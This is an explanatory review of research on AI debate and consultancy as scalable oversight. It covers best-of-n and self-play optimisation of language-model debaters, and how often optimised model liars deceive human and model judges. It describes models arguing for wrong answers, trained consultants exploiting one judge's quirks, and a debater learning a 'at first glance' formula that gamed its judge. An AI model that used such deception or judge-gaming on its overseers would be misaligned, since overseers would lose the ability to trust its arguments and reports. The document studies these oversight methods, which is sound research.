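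Optimisation can make a model a better liar even when judges are deceived less often in self-play. Suppose it raises the model's rating by 100 points when arguing for correct answers and by 60 when arguing for wrong ones. The model will then deceive judges more often against an unchanged honest opponent, but less often against an equally optimised copy of itself, because the honest copy has gained 40 points more than the liar. The self-play result therefore applies to contests between equals, which is how debate is supposed to work, and not to a strong liar facing a weak honest debater.

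The two trends are also not fully independent, because the formula for separate ratings implies that a larger correct-side advantage leads to higher accuracy in self-play. The self-play debates check this relationship on new questions and against a new kind of opponent, since no debater faced itself in the tournament.

It is harder to say how much of the trend comes from best-of-n. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and a better model may be better at finding the passage that settles a question. When Khan and colleagues plot only the best-of-n versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rises with persuasiveness, but this plot combines two models of different strength.

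In a Google DeepMind follow-up, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks, including QuALITY, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the main debater and language models of equal or lower strength as judges. They found that best-of-n sampling had little effect on judges' accuracy. Debaters with higher Elo ratings did lead to more accurate judgements, but the effect was smaller than in the earlier study. The researchers picked wrong answers at random from the remaining options instead of using the best distractors, so the liars on QuALITY probably had weaker answers to defend. Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that selection doesn't favour the liar when both sides use it, and weaker evidence that it favours the truth.

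### The opposite result in consultancy

Khan and colleagues applied the same selection to consultants, who have no opponent. As expected, consultants won more often as n increased. But the gain was larger for consultants arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell. Accuracy was only 54% when GPT-4-Turbo served as both the consultant, at best-of-16, and the judge.

The arithmetic shows how weak that is. Let h now be the share of honest consultants whom the judge believes, and d the deception rate. Half of the consultants are honest, so

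accuracy = (h + 1 − d)/2

An accuracy of 54% means that h − d is 8 percentage points, so the judge believed correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones.

Part of the decline is unavoidable. The consultant's overall win rate is w = (h + d)/2, and h can't exceed 100%, so once w is above 50%, accuracy can be at most 150% − w. If a consultant wins 90% of its sessions, the judge can't be right more than 60% of the time, and if it wins all of them, the judge is right exactly half the time. Khan and colleagues add this last point to the data when they fit their trend line, which tends to pull the line towards it. Accuracy could still have risen below this ceiling if selection had mainly helped the honest consultants, but accuracy did not rise.

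They suggest that the wrong side gained more because training had left their models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so the dishonest arguments had more room to improve. The selection scores fit this explanation, since they varied more among the 16 candidates in a round when the debater had the wrong answer. Many of the dishonest drafts were poor, and best-of-n removed them. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the spread doubles the gain from selection.

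Other studies partly support this finding. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, language models also served as judges. Consultants who argued for the right verdict raised these models' accuracy, confidently wrong ones lowered it sharply, and debate gave steadier results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its consultants to be more persuasive and found that judge accuracy was unrelated to the consultant's skill. The damage from a more persuasive consultant may therefore depend on how the consultant was optimised or on the judge.

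### Why an opponent changes the result

If dishonest drafts vary more, best-of-n should help the liar more in debate as well. Something about having an opponent must cancel that gain.

The most likely explanation is that a lie loses more of its appeal than a true argument when the other side responds. For example, the Russian spy Pashkov's remark about causing trouble near the United States supported the wrong answer until the other debater quoted the stolen invoice. A preference model that sees only the remark would score it highly. In consultancy, the remark stays persuasive because nobody mentions the invoice unless the judge happens to ask about it. In debate, the honest debater also writes 16 drafts, and a draft that includes the invoice will probably score well. Selection therefore makes the lie more persuasive on its own, but also makes the judge more likely to see the passage that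 contradicts it. The liar's improved search does less harm to the honest debater, since the story usually contains fewer passages that undermine the correct answer.

This account fits the data, and one result from Khan and colleagues supports it, though they did not test it directly. When they had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took the majority vote, accuracy rose by four points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. More careful judgement seems to help only when the transcript contains evidence for both sides.

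The opponent may not even need to reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes double consultancy, where the judge reads speeches for both answers but neither speaker has seen the other's. Judges were right 75% of the time in double consultancy and 77% in debate, so most of the protection there came from seeing both sides' evidence together. Either the models rebutted each other poorly or the judge made little use of the rebuttals.

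### What selection can and can't reach

Best-of-n chooses among arguments that the model already produces, and this limits how much it can say about better liars. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, calculate how far the method can move a model from its usual output. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected outputs and the usual ones, and prove that it is at most

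ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the bound is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is nearly exact when the same output rarely appears twice among the samples, as we expect with hundred-word arguments. The bound applies to each round separately, so the total shift over three rounds can reach about 5.5 nats.

Best-of-16 can make an argument at most 16 times as likely as it was, according to the formula that Beirami and colleagues give for the probability of each selected output. If a model comes up with a very clever kind of lie once in a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains it is 1.6%. The tournament therefore measures how judges cope with the better lies in a model's normal range. A model that had learned to lie in new ways could differ much more from the original model.

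The preference model also compares each candidate argument with a dummy opponent. In the first round, this opponent offers no evidence, so a lie that one obvious quote would refute can still get the top score. In later rounds, the transcript includes the real opponent's earlier arguments, but not its next reply, so a candidate that ignores the earlier arguments may score worse. The missing reply affects honest debaters too, but it probably hurts dishonest ones more because their arguments are easier to refute. A dishonest debater that chose its drafts by predicting the honest debater's best reply might deceive judges more often than those in this experiment.

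The scores can be hard to interpret. Both candidates in the Gorb example scored above 95%, since almost any argument beats the dummy, and it isn't clear that the difference between 95.4% and 99.98% predicts much about a debate with a real opponent. GPT-4-Turbo was also an overconfident judge. Swapping the two answers sometimes reversed its decision but left it more than 98% sure. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it is harmed by errors in that order but not by overconfidence alone.

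For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains stopped at around n = 16. In direct matches, the best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions were practically equal. There are simpler explanations for this than a limit on how persuasive an argument about these stories can be. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n samples beats a single sample, by the selecting model's own scores, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That is 94% for n = 16 and 97% for n = 32, so even a perfect selector gains little from the extra drafts. Khan and colleagues also raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, from 0.8 to 1.0 for best-of-32, and suspect that this made the drafts too erratic. Single drafts had a temperature of 0.4, so the comparisons between one draft and several mix the effects of selection and temperature.

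### When the selector and the judge differ

In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model that selected the arguments and the judge of the debates. So the liar's arguments were optimised against nearly the same judge it faced, although the judge could reason at length before deciding and the preference model had to answer at once. A real liar might not have such good access to its judge.

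To test how much this match mattered, Khan and colleagues kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but replaced the preference model with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Accuracy in self-play was lower than with the matched selector, and it rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. The researchers attribute this to the two models' different preferences. The result is hard to interpret because they kept the ratings from the original tournament, although a different selector may change how persuasive a debater is. GPT-4-Base was also so strongly biased towards whichever answer came first that it may just have been a worse selector.

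The tournament transcripts provide another test of the match between selector and judge, because GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments and three models judged them. Accuracy rose with debater strength under all three judges, but the advantage from selection was usually smaller under the two judges other than GPT-4-Turbo. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat its single draft 77% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged but only 64% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Some of this decline occurs because weaker judges are worse at telling good arguments from bad, which pushes all win rates towards 50%.

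The rankings are more informative, because a weaker judge alone would not reverse them. GPT-4-Turbo ranked Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 above Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and eight critiques, but both other judges ranked them in the opposite order. Best-of-n therefore selects partly for the preferences of the selecting model. When people judge, the selecting model always differs from the judge, so the tournament ratings may not apply to human judges.

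### Do later rounds help the liar?

Khan and colleagues report two results about later rounds that seem to contradict each other. In the first, the selection scores (the preference model's probability for the assigned answer) fell for dishonest debaters and rose for honest ones over the three rounds of a debate. They take this to mean that dishonest debaters find it harder to convince the judge as the debate goes on.

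For the second, they ran debates of up to six rounds between best-of-16 copies of GPT-4-Turbo. More rounds did not make language-model judges more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed roughly level, while that of weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo fell noticeably after the second round. The best results came after one or two rounds. They conclude that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive over time, perhaps because the honest one fails to find the best quotes.

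Both results can be true because they measure different things. In the first round, each candidate argument competes only with the dummy argument. By the second round, the transcript contains a real argument for the other answer, which should lower the liar's score even if later arguments have no effect.

The average probability can also fall without any change in who wins. For example, if the preference model assigns the liar's answer 30% in six debates and 60% in four, and the six fall to 10% while the four stay the same, the average drops from 42% to 30%, but the liar still wins the same four debates. Later rounds may mostly make the preference model more confident in judgements that were already correct.

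Level accuracy is weak evidence that liars gain from extra rounds, because it is equally consistent with rounds that help neither side. Only the decline in accuracy under weaker judges suggests that liars benefit, and those judges may lose track of a long transcript, as Khan and colleagues propose for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The other studies suggest that extra rounds have little effect. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns hardly affected accuracy, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* judges did as well after one turn, when no rebuttal was possible, as after two.

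In consultancy, extra rounds did improve the judge's overall accuracy. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less convincing as the session went on, so the dishonest ones' persuasiveness must have fallen more. Khan and colleagues suspect that the judge grows less inclined to agree with the consultant as the questions accumulate. A dishonest consultant has to produce a new answer to every question and has no opponent's argument to attack instead.

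## Human judges facing optimised model liars

Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems, and a liar that fails against a model judge might still succeed against a person. Khan and colleagues showed human judges arguments from one of their most persuasive debaters, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection. People chose the correct answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The liar deceived them in the other 12% of debates, about half as often as it deceived GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

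### The test with 21 judges

Khan and colleagues hired 30 workers at $35 an hour through Pareto, an annotation company. For a week, the workers practised on easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. They then spent a week on hard questions about the science-fiction stories without feedback. The researchers dropped nine workers for disagreeing too often with the others or for writing poor explanations. They did not select judges by accuracy, because people who supervise a system that knows more than they do will have no answer key. They later found that the workers who agreed most with the others were also generally the most accurate.

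The remaining 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The four formats were static debate, static consultancy, and interactive versions of both, in which the judge could comment between rounds. Each judge saw any given question in only one format. The models wrote a new transcript for every judgement, so two judges with the same question and format still read different arguments. The deception rates therefore average over hundreds of separate attempts to lie.

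Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version (p = 0.048). Accuracy in debate was the same whether or not the judge could comment. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear.

If debate accuracy was the same in both versions, the weaker p-value for the interactive version suggests that interactive consultancy was more accurate than static consultancy. With about 240 judgements per format, a simple comparison of proportions would give the reported p-values if debate beat static consultancy by roughly 11 percentage points and interactive consultancy by roughly 7. People may have been better at questioning a lone liar than GPT-4-Turbo, which asked the questions in static consultancy. But the judgements come from only 21 people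 and 47 questions, so they are not fully independent, and even a small correction for this could raise the p-value of 0.048 above 0.05.

Judges also rated their confidence in their answer, from 55% to 95%. In static debate, 65% of judgements had a confidence of at least 75%, and the liar won 6% of those. If overall accuracy was 88%, the liar won about 23% of the rest. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than in the human debates of 2023, where judges who were at least 95% sure were still wrong 12% of the time. The 2024 judges had spent one to two hours on a calibration exercise, and they could not report confidence above 95%.

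Deception was rarer still when Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgements on the same question and weighted them by confidence, which raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. If each judge had an independent 12% chance of being wrong, a simple majority of six, with ties broken at random, would be right 98.6% of the time. The actual figures are close to that, so the liar can have deceived most of the judges on only a few questions. The gain may come from cancelling out either judges' mistakes or weak arguments by the honest debater, because both varied from one judgement to the next.

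### Deception rates across the two studies

The deception rate for consultancy takes more work, because only about half of the consultancies contained a liar. Let m be the share of honest consultants whom judges wrongly rejected, and d the deception rate. The overall error rate was 22%, so

(m + d)/2 = 22%, and m + d = 44%

Khan and colleagues read every misjudged transcript and coded the causes of the error. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in 13% an honest consultant had chosen quotes badly. Dishonest consultants therefore caused between 74% and 87% of the errors, which puts d, the judges' error rate with dishonest consultants, between about 33% and 38%. They also observe that judges did about as well with honest consultants as in debate. If judges were 88% accurate with honest consultants, d would be about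 32%.

The table compares these rates with those Michael and colleagues found in 2023. The 2024 consultancy figures are estimates from the calculation above.

| | People, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception rate in debate | 16% | 22% | 12% |
| Deception rate in consultancy | 40% | 13% | about 33–38% |
| Honest consultants believed | 88% | 74% | about 89–94% |
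| Number of debates | 154 | 87 | about 490 |
| Number of dishonest consultancies | about 48 | 38 | about 230 |

In debate, the deception rate was only four points lower with model liars in 2024 than with human liars in 2023. That difference could be chance, and it is too confounded to interpret. The honest debater changed along with the liar, from a student to a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, and the questions were chosen more strictly. The lower rate could mean that the model lied less well, that its honest copy refuted lies better, or that the questions left less room for a plausible wrong answer.

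In consultancy, the similar deception rates of people in 2023 and the optimised model in 2024 don't show that the model had caught up with people, because the conditions differed. The 2024 judges received no feedback after their initial training, which should have helped the model. It also had to keep up the deception for only three rounds, whereas human consultancies in 2023 averaged four. But the 2024 judges had each made more than 100 judgements in pilot experiments before the main test, while participants in 2023 judged an average of about 22 sessions. That practice and the stricter choice of questions should have made the model's job harder. These effects may or may not cancel out. The human rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only about 48 sessions.

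Chance is a poor explanation for the increase from GPT-4's 13% in 2023 to the optimised model's rate of about a third (a simple test gives p ≈ 0.01). But the model, prompt, selection of drafts, questions and judges all changed between the studies, so we can't attribute the increase to best-of-n. Judges in 2024 also believed honest consultants more often, so some of the increase may reflect greater trust in consultants generally.

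Two conclusions do not depend on comparing the studies. First, a model trained to be honest can deceive people in about a third of the sessions where nobody contradicts it, so the 13% from 2023 is not an upper limit. Second, within each study, liars usually deceived judges much less often when they faced an opponent. The rate was 16% instead of 40% for human liars in 2023, and 12% instead of about 35% for the optimised model in 2024. GPT-4 in 2023 was the exception and deceived judges more often in debate than in consultancy, although that difference could be chance.

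### What the first pilot says about best-of-n

Debate showed a benefit in 2024, but it had shown none a year earlier with GPT-4 and no best-of-n. The pilot experiments are evidence against best-of-n as the explanation for this difference. Before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with the same judges. The first, in November 2023, used GPT-4-32k, the model that Michael and colleagues had used, with one draft per argument and no critiques. Judges made 567 judgements on 32 questions, and debate beat consultancy.

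Debate also did better in all six later pilots that included both formats, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times if the formats were equal. Across all the experiments, including the main test, accuracy in static debate was between 86% and 92%, compared with the 2023 figure of 78% for GPT-4 debates.

So people can benefit from debate between models without any selection of drafts. In a small replication for an AI alignment course, Fleming also found that debate could be effective with models not optimised for persuasiveness. Something else must explain the different results with GPT-4-32k, and there are several possibilities.

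Some of debate's advantage in the first pilot may have come from longer transcripts. A debate gave the judge arguments from two speakers, and until their sixth pilot Khan and colleagues did not adopt the 2023 rule that a consultant may write twice as much as a debater. Debate still won after they equalised the length, so length cannot fully explain the later results. By then, however, they were also optimising the models, so they never compared debate and consultancy at equal length with unoptimised GPT-4-32k.

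Accuracy in debate itself was higher than in 2023, and transcript length can't explain the increase. Some of it may be chance, because the 78% figure comes from only 87 debates and has a 95% interval from about 68% to 86%. The stricter choice of questions and the fixed number of rounds, which kept judges from stopping too early, probably contributed too.

The prompts differed as well. Khan and colleagues developed prompts with a private scratchpad, where the debater could list possible quotes and plan before writing. The prompts also gave advice for each round: state the case in the first, attack the opponent's argument in the second, and defend against criticism in the third. In tournaments with a model judge, the scratchpad raised persuasiveness more than the other prompt changes they tested. They were still rewriting the prompts during the pilots, so GPT-4-32k debated without some of these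 improvements.

The judges differed too, and it is hard to tell which group was better. Each 2024 judge had answered 48 questions in training and selection before the first pilot, about twice as many as the average participant judged in the whole 2023 study. But the 2023 judges kept getting feedback and had argued dishonestly themselves. Variation among the 2024 judges may also help explain why consultancy did relatively badly that year. Their accuracy varied widely with dishonest consultants, but with honest ones it varied about as little as in debate. Judges' skill with GPT-4 consultants had also varied widely in 2023. Whether debate beats consultancy may therefore depend heavily on how many of the judges are skilled questioners.

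The prompt, rules, questions and judges all changed together, so the pilots can't separate their effects. Running the 2023 prompt on the 2024 platform with the same judges would show how much of the difference was due to the prompt. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that the changes together were enough to produce an advantage for debate.

The pilots also provide little evidence that best-of-n changed how often people were deceived in debate. The number of drafts rose from one to four and then to 16, but accuracy in static debate showed no clear trend. Some pilots had fewer than 100 debates, and the questions and prompts changed each time, so an effect of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. Selection may have helped the honest debater slightly, helped the liar slightly, or had no effect.

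### Weaker debaters deceived people more often

In a later experiment, the same judges faced two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Their Elo ratings with model judges were 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the debater in the main test. Khan and colleagues collected 519 judgements on 32 new questions.

Both models were much less persuasive as consultants. The evidence is the gap between the judges' accuracy with honest consultants and their accuracy with dishonest ones. If h is the share of honest consultants they believe and w is the overall share of sessions in which they side with the consultant, then

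h − (1 − d) = h + d − 1 = 2w − 1

The gap is zero when judges believe the consultant half the time, and it grows as the consultant becomes more persuasive. The estimates above imply that judges sided with GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 in about 61–66% of sessions, close to the 64% for human consultants in 2023 and well above the 43% for GPT-4. The gap was smaller for the two weaker models, even though each also supplied the questions in its own static consultancies, which should have made the questioning easier to handle.

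In debate, however, judges were less accurate with the weaker models than in any experiment with GPT-4 models. A weaker liar therefore beat an honest copy of itself more often than a stronger liar did. We would expect this if a weak honest debater fails to find the quote that exposes a lie. The result extends the tournament's main finding, that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judgements, from model judges to people.

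The support comes only from differences between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had 16 drafts to choose from, as many as GPT-4-Turbo had in the main test, and still led to lower accuracy. Along with the flat results in the pilots, this suggests that a debater's underlying ability affects human judges more than the number of drafts does. However, the weaker models argued about a different set of questions, which may have been harder.

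The two weaker debaters, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, had very similar results with human judges, although their ratings from model judges differ by 139 points. That gap implies that Claude 2.1 would persuade a model judge in 69% of debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo are only 62 points apart, which implies a 59% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo, yet their results with human judges differed much more clearly. Khan and colleagues conclude that human judges would rank the debaters differently from model judges, because people and models find different things persuasive.

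This conclusion is plausible, but people did not judge debates between different models, so there are no human Elo ratings to compare. When a model debates itself, accuracy depends on how much better it argues for correct answers than for wrong ones, and two models can have the same gap without being equally persuasive. The consultancy results are better evidence because they directly measure how often people side with each model.

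### Is a liar tuned to a model also tuned to people?

In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo selected the drafts that human judges would read. Its selections may not be the drafts that people would find most convincing, so the optimised liar may be weaker against people than one whose drafts people had selected.

The results in consultancy fit this idea. GPT-4-Turbo accepted the optimised consultant's correct answers only 8 points more often than its wrong ones. For people, who were right 78% of the time, the difference was 56 points. The lies worked far better on the model that had selected them. But GPT-4-Turbo may be easier to fool in general, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from selecting lies that persuade that model in particular.

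Model judges gave higher ratings to debaters who wrote more. In the fifth pilot, Khan and colleagues had debaters write either 80–110 or 300–350 words per argument for human judges. Accuracy in static debate stayed in the usual range of 86–92%, so longer arguments did not give the liar any obvious advantage. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the pilots, 81% reported relying mostly on quotes. To persuade such judges, a liar has to find lines in the story that support the wrong answer, and a model judge that rewards length may select for something else.

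The 2024 team also tried the reverse, having GPT-4 judge the transcripts people had written in 2023. In a discussion after publication, one of the researchers reported that GPT-4 was more accurate on the debate transcripts than on the consultancy ones. GPT-4 and the original human judges also agreed much more often in debate. The team left the analysis out of the published study, and the researcher gave no figures.

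Higher agreement in debate may mean that an opponent brings out evidence that persuades both people and models, while judges in consultancy have to rely on how much they trust the speaker. If so, optimising a liar to persuade a model should transfer to people better in debate than in consultancy. But agreement also rises when both judges become more accurate. If GPT-4 were right in 80% of debates and 65% of consultancies, and its errors were unrelated to those of the human judges, who were right in 84% and 74%, the two would agree on 70% of debates and 57% of consultancies even if they had no shared taste in arguments.

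Another reason for caution is that the 2023 transcripts contain comments from the human judge, who often revealed which answer looked better. Khan and colleagues removed the judge's last comment for this reason when they used the same transcripts to fine-tune a model judge. If the GPT-4 judge could read such comments, some of its agreement with people would come from copying them.

The human debaters of 2023 were also writing for a human judge, so their transcripts don't show how a determined liar would treat a model judge. The researcher expected people who knew they were facing a model judge to try strange strategies aimed at its weaknesses, and would not have been surprised if these worked well enough to break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

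### Judges who start with the wrong answer

Judges on the hidden-passage task start with almost no opinion, but a liar has an easier job when the judge already believes the falsehood. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and model judges who already believed the falsehood. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden passage and relied on knowing more than the judge.

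The researchers wrote the statements so that a general misconception would make the false one attractive. For instance, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Each debater also had to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement. The researchers feared that without this rule, models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position in different words, which would have made the liar harmless.

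Human judges chose a statement, read a three-round debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore helped people give up false beliefs, but the liar still won 42% of the time, far more often than in either hidden-passage study.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than the two separate results suggest. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, and the debate group started 10 points lower. The final accuracies differ by only 9 points, which could be chance in groups of this size, and the debate group's 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

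When the researchers assigned model judges no prior belief, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044) but lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues conclude that weaker models don't reliably gain from debate.

GPT-5.2 is a partial exception to the claim in the paper's title. It made far fewer errors than people before debate, so it had less room to improve in percentage points. Debate removed 37% of its errors, compared with 28% of people's. Claude Sonnet 4's result is more worrying for anyone who wants to automate the judge, because it suggests the liar gained more from the debate than the honest debater did.

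When Carro and colleagues combined human judges by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of their methods for combining several model judges improved accuracy significantly. On the hidden-passage task, pooling judgements had helped people too, but a majority vote over repeated judgements by GPT-4-Turbo had also improved accuracy, by four points. A model liar's success rate against one kind of judge is therefore a poor guide to its success against another, particularly when the judges already have their own beliefs.

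## Experiments that train the model debater or vary its beliefs

Best-of-n picks among arguments that a model already writes, so it can't give the model new skills. A better dishonest debater might need new skills, such as planning which passages to keep from the judge. Researchers have tried to teach models such skills by training them to imitate skilled debaters and by rewarding the models for winning.

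### Imitating the human debaters

The dishonest human debaters of 2023 had practised for months, and their transcripts were available for training. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the human debaters' arguments, training it further to write as they had. Because the model could read only about 4,000 tokens at once, they shortened the stories to fit and tested it on QuALITY questions about articles from the magazine *Slate*. Its Elo rating fell between those of ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Khan and colleagues had hoped for a larger gain and attribute the shortfall to the limited reading window. Shortening the stories may also have hurt the training, because if a human debater's quote came from a part the model could not see, the example taught it to write a quote without finding it in the text.

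They also tried few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt without changing the model. Claude 2.1 received 8 or 32 debate transcripts that labelled the winner and loser, with liars and honest debaters winning equally often. Compared with no examples, 8 raised the model's rating slightly and 32 lowered it. Best-of-8 did far better than either. The examples omitted the stories, so they showed which quotes a winning liar had used but not which passages the liar had avoided.

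The human transcripts improved model judges more than model debaters. Two to four example debates raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge by up to six points. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples to give only the correct letter brought it up to the level of Claude 2.1 as a judge, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning as well made it worse.

The debaters' ratings show that imitating people was a weak method with the models of the time. They can't show whether imitation produced better liars, because they combine debates where the debater was assigned the correct answer with debates where it was assigned a wrong one.

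### Two attempts to train models to win

Ansh Radhakrishnan reported the first attempt at reinforcement learning on this task in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael followed a year later with *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Both studies trained the model against itself on QuALITY, with a hidden text, two answers and verified quotes.

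| | Radhakrishnan, 2023 | Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Anthropic's Claude 2, fine-tuned | Meta's Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on debate transcripts |
| Speeches per debater | One, without seeing the opponent's | Two, the second after seeing the opponent's first |
| Judge | Claude 2, trained on the correct answers alongside the debater | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts and then fixed |
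| Training questions | 1,586 | 1,252 in each of two iterations |
| Test questions | 500 | 433, all from the hard subset |
| Judge accuracy in debate | From 73.1% to 77.7% as the judge trained | 4 points higher after the debater trained |
| Judge accuracy in consultancy | No consultancy baseline | No clear change |

Radhakrishnan limited each debater to one speech because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. The two arguments went to the judge model, and the reward for an argument was

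r = ℓ(assigned answer) − ℓ(other answer)

where ℓ is the judge's logit, the raw score that it gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. The difference equals the logarithm of the odds. If the judge gives the assigned answer 90% and the other 10%, the winning argument earns ln(9), or about 2.2, and the losing one earns −2.2. The same model wrote both arguments, so half of its training was practice in defending wrong answers.

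The debater became more persuasive with training, and best-of-n increased its rating further. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4.6 points. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67% accuracy, so the benefit of reading the debate grew from about 6 points to about 11.

This gain came from training the judge. The accuracy figures pool debates from all the debaters and differ only in the amount of judge training. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect when he plotted accuracy against the debaters' ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a judge with an answer key can learn to evaluate debates better, but it gives little evidence that stronger debaters lead to more accurate judgements.

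Training changed how the model argued for wrong answers. In early runs, when only the debater was learning, it always opened its case for the wrong answer by granting that the correct one might look right "at first glance", then claimed that a closer look favoured its own. The judge rewarded this formula. The problem went away once Radhakrishnan trained the judge in parallel, probably because a judge trained with the answer key could learn that the phrase signalled a dishonest debater.

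A transcript from the strongest debater shows a less superficial kind of lie. In the story, a man, Dan, directs an alien, Blote, to a building, and the question asks where Dan has brought him. The correct answer is a prison, and the wrong one is a time machine factory. The dishonest copy used genuine quotes in which Dan misleads Blote by finding "Time, Incorporated" in a directory and pointing out the building. The honest copy quoted the line that reveals the trick, "This is where they do time", but the software marked the quote as unverified, which can happen after even a small copying error. The honest copy's slip may have helped the dishonest copy as much as the dishonest copy's own skill did.

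### Self-play with a fixed judge

Arnesen and colleagues gave no one the correct answers during training. Their debater first imitated 564 speeches from human debates and 2,010 from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, so a language model wrote about four fifths of these speeches. The debater then improved through self-play, using a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is better.

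To create the pairs, one debater wrote two versions of its first speech, and then two versions of its second speech for each of those. This gave four complete transcripts for the judge to score. A speech's score C is the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side across the transcripts that contain the speech. For two speeches y₀ and y₁ written from the same prompt, the training target was

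P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

where σ is the logistic function and γ was 7 in debate. If one speech leaves the judge at 80% for the speaker's side and the other at 60%, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. Training adjusts the model so that its own preference between the two matches this target. The model's preference is

P_θ = σ(β[ln(π(y₀)/π₀(y₀)) − ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁))])

Here π is the probability the model gives to a speech, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Standard DPO uses only which speech was better, while the modified version also uses how much better it was. The modified version produced stronger debaters in a direct comparison.

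Arnesen and colleagues first had to train the judge, because an untrained GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have made lying without an opponent too easy. They fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from the 2023 and 2024 experiments, and it became more accurate and better calibrated. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong.

The imitation-only version of the debater had an expected win rate of 31% against the average version from different points in training, and the fully trained version had one of 67%. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶), so the dishonest copy's deception rate fell by the same amount. After training, debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. The result supports the earlier best-of-n finding that more persuasive debaters help the judge, and extends it to a model whose behavior was changed by training.

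The lone liar, by contrast, improved. Judges sided with the consultant in 36% of sessions before this training and in about 50% after it, while their accuracy stayed close to its average of 68%. As before, let h be the share of honest consultants whom the judge believes and d the deception rate. An accuracy of 68% means that h − d is 36 points, and a win rate w means that h + d = 2w. So

before training: h + d = 72%, which gives h = 54% and d = 18%

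after training: h + d = 100%, which gives h = 68% and d = 32%

On these estimates, the dishonest consultant's deception rate rose 14 points, nearly doubling, and honest consultants also gained 14 points. The judge became more likely to believe the consultant but no better or worse at telling true answers from false ones. Part of the change may have come from the judge's reaction to unfamiliar writing. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge distrusted the untrained consultant because the judge had been trained on transcripts by people and GPT-4-Turbo.

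The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer words than before training, although this drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech repeated the first, so its wins did not come from giving more evidence. Its success also depended more on the particular judge. Across debaters, win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge correlated at 0.98 with those under the trained judge, but across consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that consultants learned to exploit one judge's quirks, while debaters learned arguments that persuade more generally. The debaters' high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, are related models and may share a weakness, such as a bias toward long quotes.

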